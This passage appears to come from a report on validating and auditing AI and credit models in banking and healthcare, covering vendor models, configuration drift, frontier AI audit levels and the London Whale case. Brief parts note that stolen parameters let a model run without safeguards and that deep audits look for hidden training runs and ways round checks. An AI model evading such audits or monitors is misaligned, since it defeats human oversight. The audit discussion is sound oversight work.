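Developers often object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards, and argue that together these can make the risk comparable to those developers already accept, such as employees leaking information.

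In a controlled computing environment, the reviewer sends an analysis to the developer's servers and receives the results, while the parameters stay on those servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the reviewer can run any white-box analysis this way. Deciding which results to return is difficult. A few parameters are probably harmless, but certain combinations of parameters and internal values could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection.

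In a related arrangement, the reviewer writes and debugs tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real system. At the lender, an outside reviewer could receive invented loan records with the right columns and write a script that compares default rates for blank and completed fields. The lender would run the script on the real records and return only the totals.

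On-site inspection gives reviewers more freedom. They work at the developer's premises, on machines they can't remove the model from. This costs more but lets them follow up a surprising result immediately. Casper and colleagues compare these inspections to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

Legal safeguards can support both arrangements. Financial auditors already see confidential records under non-disclosure clauses, contracts that define the scope of their work, and rules against conflicts of interest. A contract for a model review could use the same terms. It should also name the staff the reviewer may question, because the lender's training file doesn't record who received the short form.

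## When the model belongs to an outside supplier

A lender that builds its own loan-default model can give its validator the code, the training file and the parameters. If it buys the model, the supplier decides what the validator sees. Some purchased models run on the buyer's computers. Others are hosted, meaning they stay on the supplier's servers and the buyer sends each case there for an answer.

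*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. Firms rated 16% of supplier-provided uses as highly material, the same share as for AI uses overall, so they weren't limiting outside models to minor jobs. In risk and compliance departments, 64% of AI uses came from outside, so the people who review other departments' models depend heavily on suppliers themselves. These figures are two years old, and the Bank expected firms' reliance on suppliers to keep growing, so the current share is probably higher.

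### Why suppliers withhold code, data and parameters

The most obvious reason for a supplier to withhold a model's parameters is trade secrecy. The parameters are most of what the supplier sells, and a customer who copied them could stop paying.

Security is a separate concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a thief who steals a model's parameters can run it without the safeguards the supplier built around its service. Developers also withhold some details about their safeguards that could help criminals bypass them. Privacy rules can restrict a supplier from sharing training records, and export controls can limit which foreign nationals may see certain information.

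When a model belongs to an outside supplier, the contract determines what the buyer is entitled to, and small buyers have little influence over it. Many banks depend on core service providers, companies that run their main account and payment systems, and a small bank can't easily threaten to leave one. US regulators said in September that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence, the checks a bank makes before and during a contract (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

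If a supplier refuses access to its model, the buyer can find out how much of the refusal is about secrecy by offering a safer arrangement, such as a script that the supplier runs itself. A supplier that refuses this too probably has another reason, such as saving its staff's time or hiding an embarrassing result.

### SR 26-2 on vendor models

In the Federal Reserve guidance, SR 26-2, the agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a vendor's model that it would have for one built in-house, but they consider the same principles applicable. They describe it as sound practice for the bank or an outside party to validate the vendor's model, and for the bank to understand its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank should also keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes and justify any adjustments made to fit the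 model to its business.

Suppose the lender buys its default model from a credit-scoring company that trained it on loans pooled from twelve lenders. One of the twelve used the short form that didn't ask existing customers about their employer.

The lender can check performance itself by having the model score the lender's past loans. The lender can also learn a fair amount about the design. The supplier might disclose that the model consists of decision trees, uses 40 fields and treats a blank as a separate category, and the lender's validator can explore the rest by querying the model.

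The development data is much harder to check. A good supplier could provide the number of loans, the years they cover and the share of blanks in each field. But the people who can explain the blanks work on a product team at another lender. The buyer can't contact them, and the supplier may never have asked them.

SR 26-2 doesn't specify whether "understanding" the development data means having read a description of it or being able to judge whether it suits the bank's own customers. A bank can meet the first standard, but many will fail the second through no fault of their own. A validator can at least mark each statement about a vendor model as either checked by the bank or taken from the supplier.

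SR 26-2 does not cover the rented chatbot because it is a generative system. Banks have to rely instead on their general rules for dealing with suppliers, which the agencies are now rewriting.

### The proposed third-party guidance

On 11 September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace the 2023 guidance. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reported that the agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December. The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new version.

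Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shift from prescribed steps towards the bank's own judgement. The agencies recognise that a young technology company may have a short track record, refuse on-site visits or be unable to share some information a bank requests. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors make up for these limitations. Examiners would consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. The bank would still be responsible for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities.

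There is a reasonable case for this. The agencies acknowledge that people have read the 2023 guidance as discouraging deals with newer suppliers, and they want to avoid "check-the-box exercises". A thick file of supplier questionnaires would not have exposed the blank employer field.

But the proposal also omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and monitoring. A small bank could show such a list to a supplier and say that its regulator expected these terms. I suspect that without the lists, the banks with the least bargaining power will get less information than they do now.

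The proposed definition of a higher-risk relationship also fits models poorly, because it covers relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. The model the lender bought could run without interruption while underpricing loans to people with no job. A bank that reads the definition narrowly might plan carefully for an outage but barely check the model's scores.

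Banks could also stop keeping extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers, such as those that handle clerical work. In the 2024 survey, firms counted embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over three years. If a supplier of office software adds a model to its product, a bank that no longer lists the supplier may not notice that it now has a model to review.

### Tests on the buyer's own data

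The best substitute for missing information about a supplier's model is usually a test on the buyer's own cases, because the supplier can't choose them. The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model on their own records found it much less accurate than the company had reported.

However, the test covers only the kinds of case the buyer already has. Suppose the lender has 20,000 past loans, all made in branches where staff filled in the employer for every applicant. The lender is about to open a website where that field is optional. The bought model predicts 1,000 defaults among the past loans, and 1,000 occurred. This is good evidence that the model suits branch customers, but it doesn't show how the model handles blank employer fields, because the records contain none.

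The validator can partly fix this with a sensitivity test. If the validator deleted the employers' names, the predicted risk would fall, even though no real borrower in the file left the field blank. The validator could then ask the supplier why a blank employer field lowers the predicted risk.

If the lender was one of the twelve that contributed loans to the pooled data, its own records may be in the training data, and testing on them would make the model look better than it is. A fair test uses only loans that the supplier never had, so the validator needs to know when the supplier collected its data and from whom. The contract also has to permit the testing, since a supplier may cap or forbid large batches of queries to stop customers from copying the model.

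### Supplier documents and audit rights

A supplier's documentation records what the company is willing to put in writing. It has some value because a false statement may give the buyer a legal claim. But the supplier chooses the measures and definitions, as Epic did when it defined sepsis from billing codes. A validator learns more by using the documents to design tests than by checking that every heading is present.

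An audit right is a contract term that lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's records and systems or question its staff. In principle, the inspection can cover the training data, which the buyer can't examine by querying the model. At the credit-scoring company, an inspector could group the records with blank employer fields by lender, see that nearly all the safe ones came from one lender, and ask that lender why.

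A contractual right to inspect the supplier helps only if someone carries out a proper inspection. A small bank may have nobody qualified to do so, and a supplier with thousands of customers will prefer to send them all the same report. The clause also needs to cover models specifically, because an inspector with a right to examine only data security and financial records could finish the inspection without seeing how the supplier prepared its training data.

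The contract should also specify what happens if the supplier refuses a request. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when they are denied access without adequate justification, as is established practice in financial auditing. A bank could apply the same rule by treating an unanswered question about missing values as a failed test.

### When a hosted model changes after approval

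All these checks apply to the model as it was on the day they were run. The supplier of a hosted model can change it overnight, while a model installed on the bank's own computers stays the same until someone at the bank updates it.

The supplier may also change the system around the model without changing the model's parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls such changes "configuration drift" when they make earlier results out of date. The supplier might loosen a filter, edit the model's standing instructions, connect it to a new source of documents, or send some customers' questions to a different model at busy times. Any of these could change what the chatbot tells a borrower, even though the model's name and version number stay the same.

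A bank can ask its supplier for notice of changes and for the right to stay on the approved version for a set period. The supplier's engineers may consider a new filter threshold routine maintenance and not report it, so the notice clause should list the kinds of change that count, including filters, instructions, routing and data sources. It should also give the bank enough time to retest before a change takes effect. A security fix may not be able to wait that long, so the contract also needs a rule for urgent changes.

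The supplier may not give notice of every change, so the bank should also test for changes itself. This is easy for a credit model, because an unchanged model gives the same score to the same application. A chatbot words its answers differently each time, so the bank has to compare error rates.

Suppose the bank keeps 500 customer questions and staff mark the chatbot's answers. The approved version got 10 wrong, or 2%. After an unannounced update, the chatbot gets 20 wrong, or 4%. If the two runs count as independent samples, the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors, so a tester who investigates only gaps of more than two would not investigate this one. With 2,000 questions and the same error rates, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors, but staff would have to mark four times as many answers.

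The test questions should also reach the model by the same route as customers' questions and at different times of day. If the supplier sends evening traffic to a cheaper model, tests run only on Monday mornings will miss that model.

### Certification and refusal to buy

A small bank can't do all of this for every supplier, which makes a shared certificate attractive. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported in August that the FDIC was in early talks with bank trade groups about a body that would certify technology suppliers that pass voluntary due diligence checks. The proposed third-party guidance would also acknowledge that banks can join a consortium or a standard-setting organisation, or consider the results of outside auditors' work.

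Some certificates already cover AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new combination of a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's internal controls, and an AIUC-1 certification, which involves technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retests. The retests help with configuration drift, though a change made the day after a test could go unexamined for three months.

A certificate shows that a supplier met the certifier's criteria, which may differ from the buyer's. Desai, who heads a company that sells such assessments, warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. The credit-scoring company could deserve a data-security certificate and still sell a model that gives applicants higher scores when the employer field is blank.

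The remaining option is not to buy, which needs no cooperation from the supplier. This is the right decision when a high-stakes use depends on facts that the supplier won't disclose and the buyer can't test. Rejecting a model doesn't show that it is bad, and the alternative may be worse. If a lender turns down a well-tested vendor model and has two inexperienced analysts build one instead, the new model could have more faults, although the lender would be able to look for them.

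Approving a model for only some uses is often more practical than refusing it outright, and a firm can do this even if it has little bargaining power with the supplier. A lender could use a bought model only for applicants who name an employer and send the others to a loan officer. A hosted chatbot could explain products but not discuss whether a particular customer qualifies.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

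If individual buyers can't inspect a large AI developer, one auditor could do it for all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes such audits for the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it supports. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on trust.

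| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
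| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything in level 3, plus unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware | Very little, apart from the absence of unknown ways to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

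A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they can't establish whether staff do what the documents describe.

At level 2, auditors spend months on the audit and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They could still miss careful fraud or a problem in a system they didn't sample. The authors estimate the cost at $1 million or more.

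They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models, because it is the highest level auditors have achieved so far. Developers with the most advanced models should aim to reach level 2 soon.

Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools and institutions that did not exist when the authors wrote the paper. To rule out hidden training runs, an auditor has to account for how the company uses its computing power, which the authors consider technically hard to do well. Deep access also requires a secure environment where neither the auditor nor the company can see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. At level 3, several accredited auditors would work for years, paid by someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body could inspect the audit itself.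 Level 4 adds checks for hardware tampering, and the authors think it may be needed for purposes such as verifying a US-China agreement.

### The White House accord

Six large developers (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since promised to hire auditors, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Desai, it calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the companies' safety controls work.

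The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

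None of these dated commitments covers what the auditor may examine, so access seems to depend on what each company agrees with the auditor it hires. Desai objects that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her company could profit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a company could hire an external auditor for either a three-week test through the public service or a year of work inside the company.

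*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This matters to a bank that lets an AI agent into its payment system, but has much less to do with whether a chatbot describes a loan correctly.

### How far a bank or hospital could rely on a supplier's audit

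*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a good case for some reliance on shared audits. They would spare each buyer from evaluating a frontier model alone, which would most help firms with few AI specialists. An auditor with level 2 access could also check things no customer can, such as whether the developer followed its own release rules and reported its test results fairly.

But the proposal leaves out companies that only use other people's models, and says those uses will probably need their own assessments. In its example of a level 1 finding, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding would be useful to a bank's approval committee, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot gives customers the right repayment dates.

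The bank also changes the system by adding its own instructions and documents, and perhaps a connection to customers' accounts. The authors warn that combining safe components can make an unsafe system. An auditor may also have examined the developer's flagship model, while the bank rents a smaller, cheaper one.

Hospitals have the same problem. The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta, and no audit of Epic could have set them. A hospital that rents a language model to draft discharge summaries has to use its own patients' notes to check whether the drafts leave out allergies. By the rule of three, finding no such omission in 3,000 randomly chosen drafts would put the rate below about one in 1,000, as long as the system stays the same.

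An audit could therefore replace some of the buyer's questions to the supplier, but very little of the testing for the buyer's own use. Before relying on an audit, the buyer needs to know the assurance level, the exact versions and settings examined, what the auditor excluded, and which changes would make the findings out of date. It may not be able to get all of this, because the authors expect full reports to go to the developer's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, while outsiders may get only a summary or a redacted version. With only that, the bank's validator would know roughly as much about the supplier's model as a compliance officer knows about one built in-house.

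## Why a completed review can create false confidence

A bank that receives only the summary of a supplier's audit can still comply with its policy by filing the summary and marking the item for outside assurance as done. The approval committee then feels surer about the model, although it may have learned almost nothing about it. This is procedural confidence, the belief that a model is sound because people completed the review steps, regardless of what those steps could have revealed.

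### How a doubt disappears

At the lender whose model treats a blank employer field as a sign of safety, the developer might write a 60-page file with the AUC, calibration by age and region, and a SHAP chart of the ten most influential fields. Everything in the file would be true, but it would have no separate results for applicants with a blank employer field, because the developer never thought to produce them. Everyone who reviewed the model later would start from this file.

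The validator has three weeks for the review and a template to fill in. One item is whether the documentation covers missing data. A paragraph in the documentation says that the model treats blanks as a separate category, so the validator ticks "yes". Confirming that the paragraph exists takes a minute, but checking that the treatment is right could take days. The validator also notes that nobody could explain why 5% of the employer fields are blank.

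Someone then condenses the validation report to one page for the committee and groups the remark with eleven others under "minor documentation points, all with agreed actions". The compliance officer reads this page and writes that there are no material findings.

By the time the committee meets, the lender has booked the advertising. Members would have to justify a delay but not an approval, and the only evidence for a delay is on a page that isn't in the committee's pack. The committee approves the model on condition that the developer looks into missing values within six months.

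A year later, another team copies the treatment of blanks into a credit card model because it comes from an approved model. Internal auditors find the file complete, and the bank tells its examiner that the model passed validation. Only one person looked at the blanks, and that person had a doubt, but it now looks as if five or six people have checked the model.

### Would a faulty model have failed the review?

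A committee can test its confidence in a review by asking whether the review would have reached a different result if the model had been faulty. If not, the approval is not evidence that the model is sound, however much work went into the review.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models that reach a committee have a serious fault. A review that mostly checks documents approves 95% of the sound models and 90% of the faulty ones, or 76 sound models and 18 faulty ones. About 19% of the approved models are faulty, compared with 20% before the review. A more thorough review, which could have the same number of pages and signatures, also approves 95% of the sound models but only 30% of the faulty ones, or six of them. About 7% of the models it approves are faulty.

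In general, the odds that an approved model is faulty are the odds before the review multiplied by

P(approval if faulty) / P(approval if sound).

When this ratio is close to 1, the approval says almost nothing about the model.

No bank knows these probabilities for its own reviews, but it can ask of each step whether it would detect each kind of fault. The lender's model would have passed the held-out accuracy test and the template's documentation question with or without the blank-field fault. A sensitivity test that blanked the field would have exposed the fault. A committee member with no technical training can ask a validator which figure in the report would look different if the model handled missing values wrongly.

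A bank could also measure the ratio by planting a fault in a copy of a model and putting it through the usual review, as researchers do when they test explanation tools. This would be expensive and possibly embarrassing. The result would apply only to similar faults, since a review that is good at catching leaked data can still be very bad at catching a biased sample.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The losses arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Other traders nicknamed one of the office's traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. In this case, a specialist approved a model that any trained person could have read, because it consisted of spreadsheets.

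The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in this case one in twenty. Banks use VaR to limit how much risk traders take. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that the office exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides the bank filed that July, the bank did so because it expected a new model to produce a lower VaR.

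The bank approved the new model at the end of January. The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back within its limit without any sales. Over the first quarter, the traders roughly tripled the face value of the credit portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The bank's Model Review Group had seen some of the model's weaknesses. Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, summarises the technical appendix to the bank's own investigation. The reviewers knew that staff had to copy and paste data by hand between spreadsheets. They also knew that the model gave some rarely traded positions the same price from one day to the next, which made those positions look less volatile than they were. They approved the model anyway and said the office should automate the spreadsheets and fix the pricing.

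The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) gives some reasons why the model's flaws got through review. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The reviewers asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results closely enough. The Chief Investment Office pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws they saw. Some of the office's own risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

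After the losses, the Model Review Group reviewed the model again and found that nobody had automated the spreadsheets and that there were further errors. The worst was in a formula for the relative change in a rate, which "divided by their sum instead of their average". If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The mistake therefore halved every measured change, and so halved the volatility used to calculate VaR. The bank could not say exactly how much this lowered the final figure.

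A better back-test could have caught an error of that size. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct VaR on 5% of days, or about three days in 60 trading days. They exceed a VaR of half the right size on about 21% of days, or about twelve in 60. Reviewers could have caught the error by noticing that losses kept exceeding the estimate, even if they never found the faulty formula.

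The reviewers approved a model they knew was flawed, so those flaws were not enough to make it fail the review. They recorded their doubts as conditions of approval, but nobody checked that the office met those conditions.

Kwak argues that the direction of the error mattered. If the formula had doubled the volatility, VaR would have risen, the traders would have had to cut their bets, and the bank's specialists would have inspected the model to find out why. Errors that allow more risk get through because nobody has a reason to complain. The bank approved the VaR model, which let the traders take more risk, but the Senate report shows that an estimate that would have restrained them was challenged. In February 2012, a separate risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk officer in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

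The fault in the lender's model is convenient in the same way, because it makes more applicants look creditworthy. If the model had wrongly rejected people who left the employer field blank, the sales team would probably have noticed within weeks.

The new VaR model did not cause the losses by itself. According to the Senate report, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, so it might have ignored warnings from a correct VaR model too. But the approval reassured people who had never seen the spreadsheets. Senate investigators found that the bank had told the OCC about the breach and the coming model in January, and that the OCC did not ask about either. In July, two months after dropping the model, the bank still cited approval by an "independent Model Review Group" in its slides.

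When the bank went back to its old model in May, it restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It later paid about $1 billion in penalties to US and British regulators. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports that the bank replaced the senior managers responsible, took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved, and cut its chief executive's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million. A board committee recommended that directors receive more systematic reports on model risk and model approval, and that the board tell management what capabilities, stature and independence it expected risk staff to have.

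The second recommendation comes closer to addressing what went wrong. Reports to directors help if they list the conditions attached to each approval and show whether anyone has met them. Otherwise directors, like others before them, see only a summary.

### How people respond to explanations

Approval packs often contain a chart explaining how the model works. The chart can leave out important behaviour, and even an accurate one helps only if people read it correctly and act on it.

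In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The data scientists used either SHAP or graphs of an interpretable model. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as filling in missing ages with the average age. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many trusted the tools anyway, sometimes because the tools were popular and publicly available, and some invented plausible explanations for patterns that should have worried them. A committee member who sees the same chart on a slide has less training than these data scientists and can't explore the model.

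Interpretable models are supposed to be easier to review. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments where 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at anticipating its predictions. But the model priced some unusual apartments far too high, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights were worse at correcting these mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload. When they pointed out the unusual features in a later experiment, the difference largely disappeared.

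This result complicates the case for readable models but doesn't refute it. The participants judged one apartment at a time and were not looking for faults in the formula, whereas a compliance officer who reads a scorecard line by line has a different task. Still, a firm can't assume that people will notice a visible fault unless somebody directs their attention to it.

The medical evidence is closer to high-stakes work. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose invented patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first worked alone and got 73% of the diagnoses right. They then had help from an AI model that was either sound or deliberately biased. One biased version favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map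 marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis.

| Help from the AI model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound prediction | +2.9 |
| Sound prediction with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations should have alerted the clinicians to the biased models, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points, which could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to treat a strange heat map as a warning.

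Training may not be enough to fix this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got sound advice.

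All these studies tested people who build models or use their outputs, and none tested a committee or compliance officer reviewing an approval pack. The closest to a sign-off decision is probably *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), in which Lakkaraju and Bastani asked people with legal training whether they trusted a model for bail decisions. The model used race and gender, but participants were nearly ten times as likely to trust it when the explanation replaced those factors with related ones.

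Approvers could do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. They have more time than a clinician reading a vignette, and they can send questions back. But they see fewer cases, and the explanations they see come from a team that wants the model approved. Still, the experiments justify asking what an explanation in the pack adds to the evidence, since people often trust explanations they can't describe.

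### What British firms say they understand

Many firms seem to know that their understanding is incomplete. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they fully understood it. Firms mostly attributed their partial understanding to the use of models from outside suppliers.

The same firms had many procedures for governing AI. Of those already using AI, 84% had named a person accountable for their AI framework, 81% used some method of explaining their models, and over half had nine or more governance measures specific to AI. The percentages have different bases, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. Of the 118 firms, about 74 had an accountable person, but only about 34 claimed complete understanding. So at least about 40 firms had made someone accountable for AI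 they did not claim to understand completely.

That may be sensible, because a firm most needs someone in charge when it doesn't fully understand its models. The 34% may deserve more suspicion because the firms rated themselves, and one that rents a language model with billions of parameters could claim complete understanding after reading all the supplier's documents.

The median firm expected its AI uses to rise from 9 to 21 within three years of the survey. Unless firms have also added reviewers or simplified their models, the share that completely understand the AI they use has probably fallen since the survey.

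### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an entire audit system can produce little evidence. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. Employers must also publish a summary of each audit's results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Even a very biased tool can therefore complete the process. The law relies on candidates, journalists and regulators to read the published figures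 and respond.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer can reason that its recruiters make the final choice, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell this employer from one that has no tool or one that is ignoring the law.

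In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the state comptroller's office then reviewed the city agency in charge of enforcing the law. The agency relied mostly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of them. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

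That last comparison is about as close as real enforcement gets to a test of whether a review can find faults. Both teams looked at the same companies, and one found at least 17 times as many problems. These were potential violations that had not been proven, so the true ratio may be lower. But until the comptroller's review, the public record suggested that 31 of the 32 companies had complied.

### Doubts about human oversight

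A New York employer can avoid an audit by having a recruiter make the final decision, on the assumption that a person will catch the tool's mistakes. Green (2022) challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 policies. Some of them ban fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

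Green makes two objections to policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, people generally can't do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice and overrule good advice, and explaining an algorithm to them doesn't make them reliable judges of it. Second, the policies give faulty algorithms legitimacy. An agency can defend a dubious tool by pointing to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when the tool goes wrong.

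Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification before the agency goes ahead. A bank could adopt the requirement for evidence that oversight works. If a committee approves a loan model because loan officers will review its recommendations, it could ask for a trial in which the officers see some deliberately wrong recommendations. If they catch only 5 of 100, the committee should treat the model as if it made the decisions alone.

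Financial regulators have begun to share some of these doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. The OCC's November framework still relies heavily on human oversight for more consequential uses, so regulators have not settled on one view.

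The shift towards accountability makes sense for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, because nobody can check each one. It also gives a senior manager a reason to pay for better tests. But it could also make people confident in a model merely because a procedure was followed. Readers can't tell from an accountable executive's name on a form what that executive understands about the model, and many firms in the British survey had named an executive but lacked that understanding.

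Green's evidence mainly concerns people who decide individual cases with an algorithm's advice. This limit matters for banks because someone who monitors overall figures, such as the rate of blank employer fields in new applications, has a much easier job than someone who must spot a single bad recommendation.

### The value of procedure

A bank is still better off with forms and committees, which leave a record of what reviewers found. Investigators could reconstruct the London Whale approval because the reviewers had written down their conditions. The record showed that the reviewers had noticed the manual spreadsheets and that the failure came afterward. Without it, the bank might have concluded that nobody had noticed them, and trained its reviewers to spot problems they had already spotted.

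Procedure also makes a particular person responsible for each task, so the developer and the validator do not each assume that the other has looked at missing values. It probably deters careless work too, because a developer who expects a validator to rerun the tests has a reason to run them properly. Deterrence is hard to measure because the faults it prevents never appear in any report, so a critic who counts only the faults the process missed will underrate it.

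Evidence on what a procedure can achieve is better in surgery than in banking. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required hospitals to report their use of such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance.

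The two studies differ in many ways, and Ontario's lower death rate left less room for improvement. A plausible explanation for the different results is that the first hospitals had training and support to change how their surgical teams worked, while many in Ontario mainly had to report that they used the list. The lender's template has the same weakness, because reviewers only have to confirm that the documentation covers missing data. A one-sentence change could require them to record the number of blanks in each field, the default rate among those records, and the name of the person who explained how the blanks arose.

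## Who is liable when a firm cannot explain its model

A firm is rarely liable just for using a model it can't explain. A claimant or regulator usually alleges one of four things: that the firm didn't give a person proper reasons for a decision, that the decision was unlawful, that the firm's controls were inadequate, or that someone described the model falsely. Opacity, meaning that people can't tell how the model reaches its outputs, matters differently for each.

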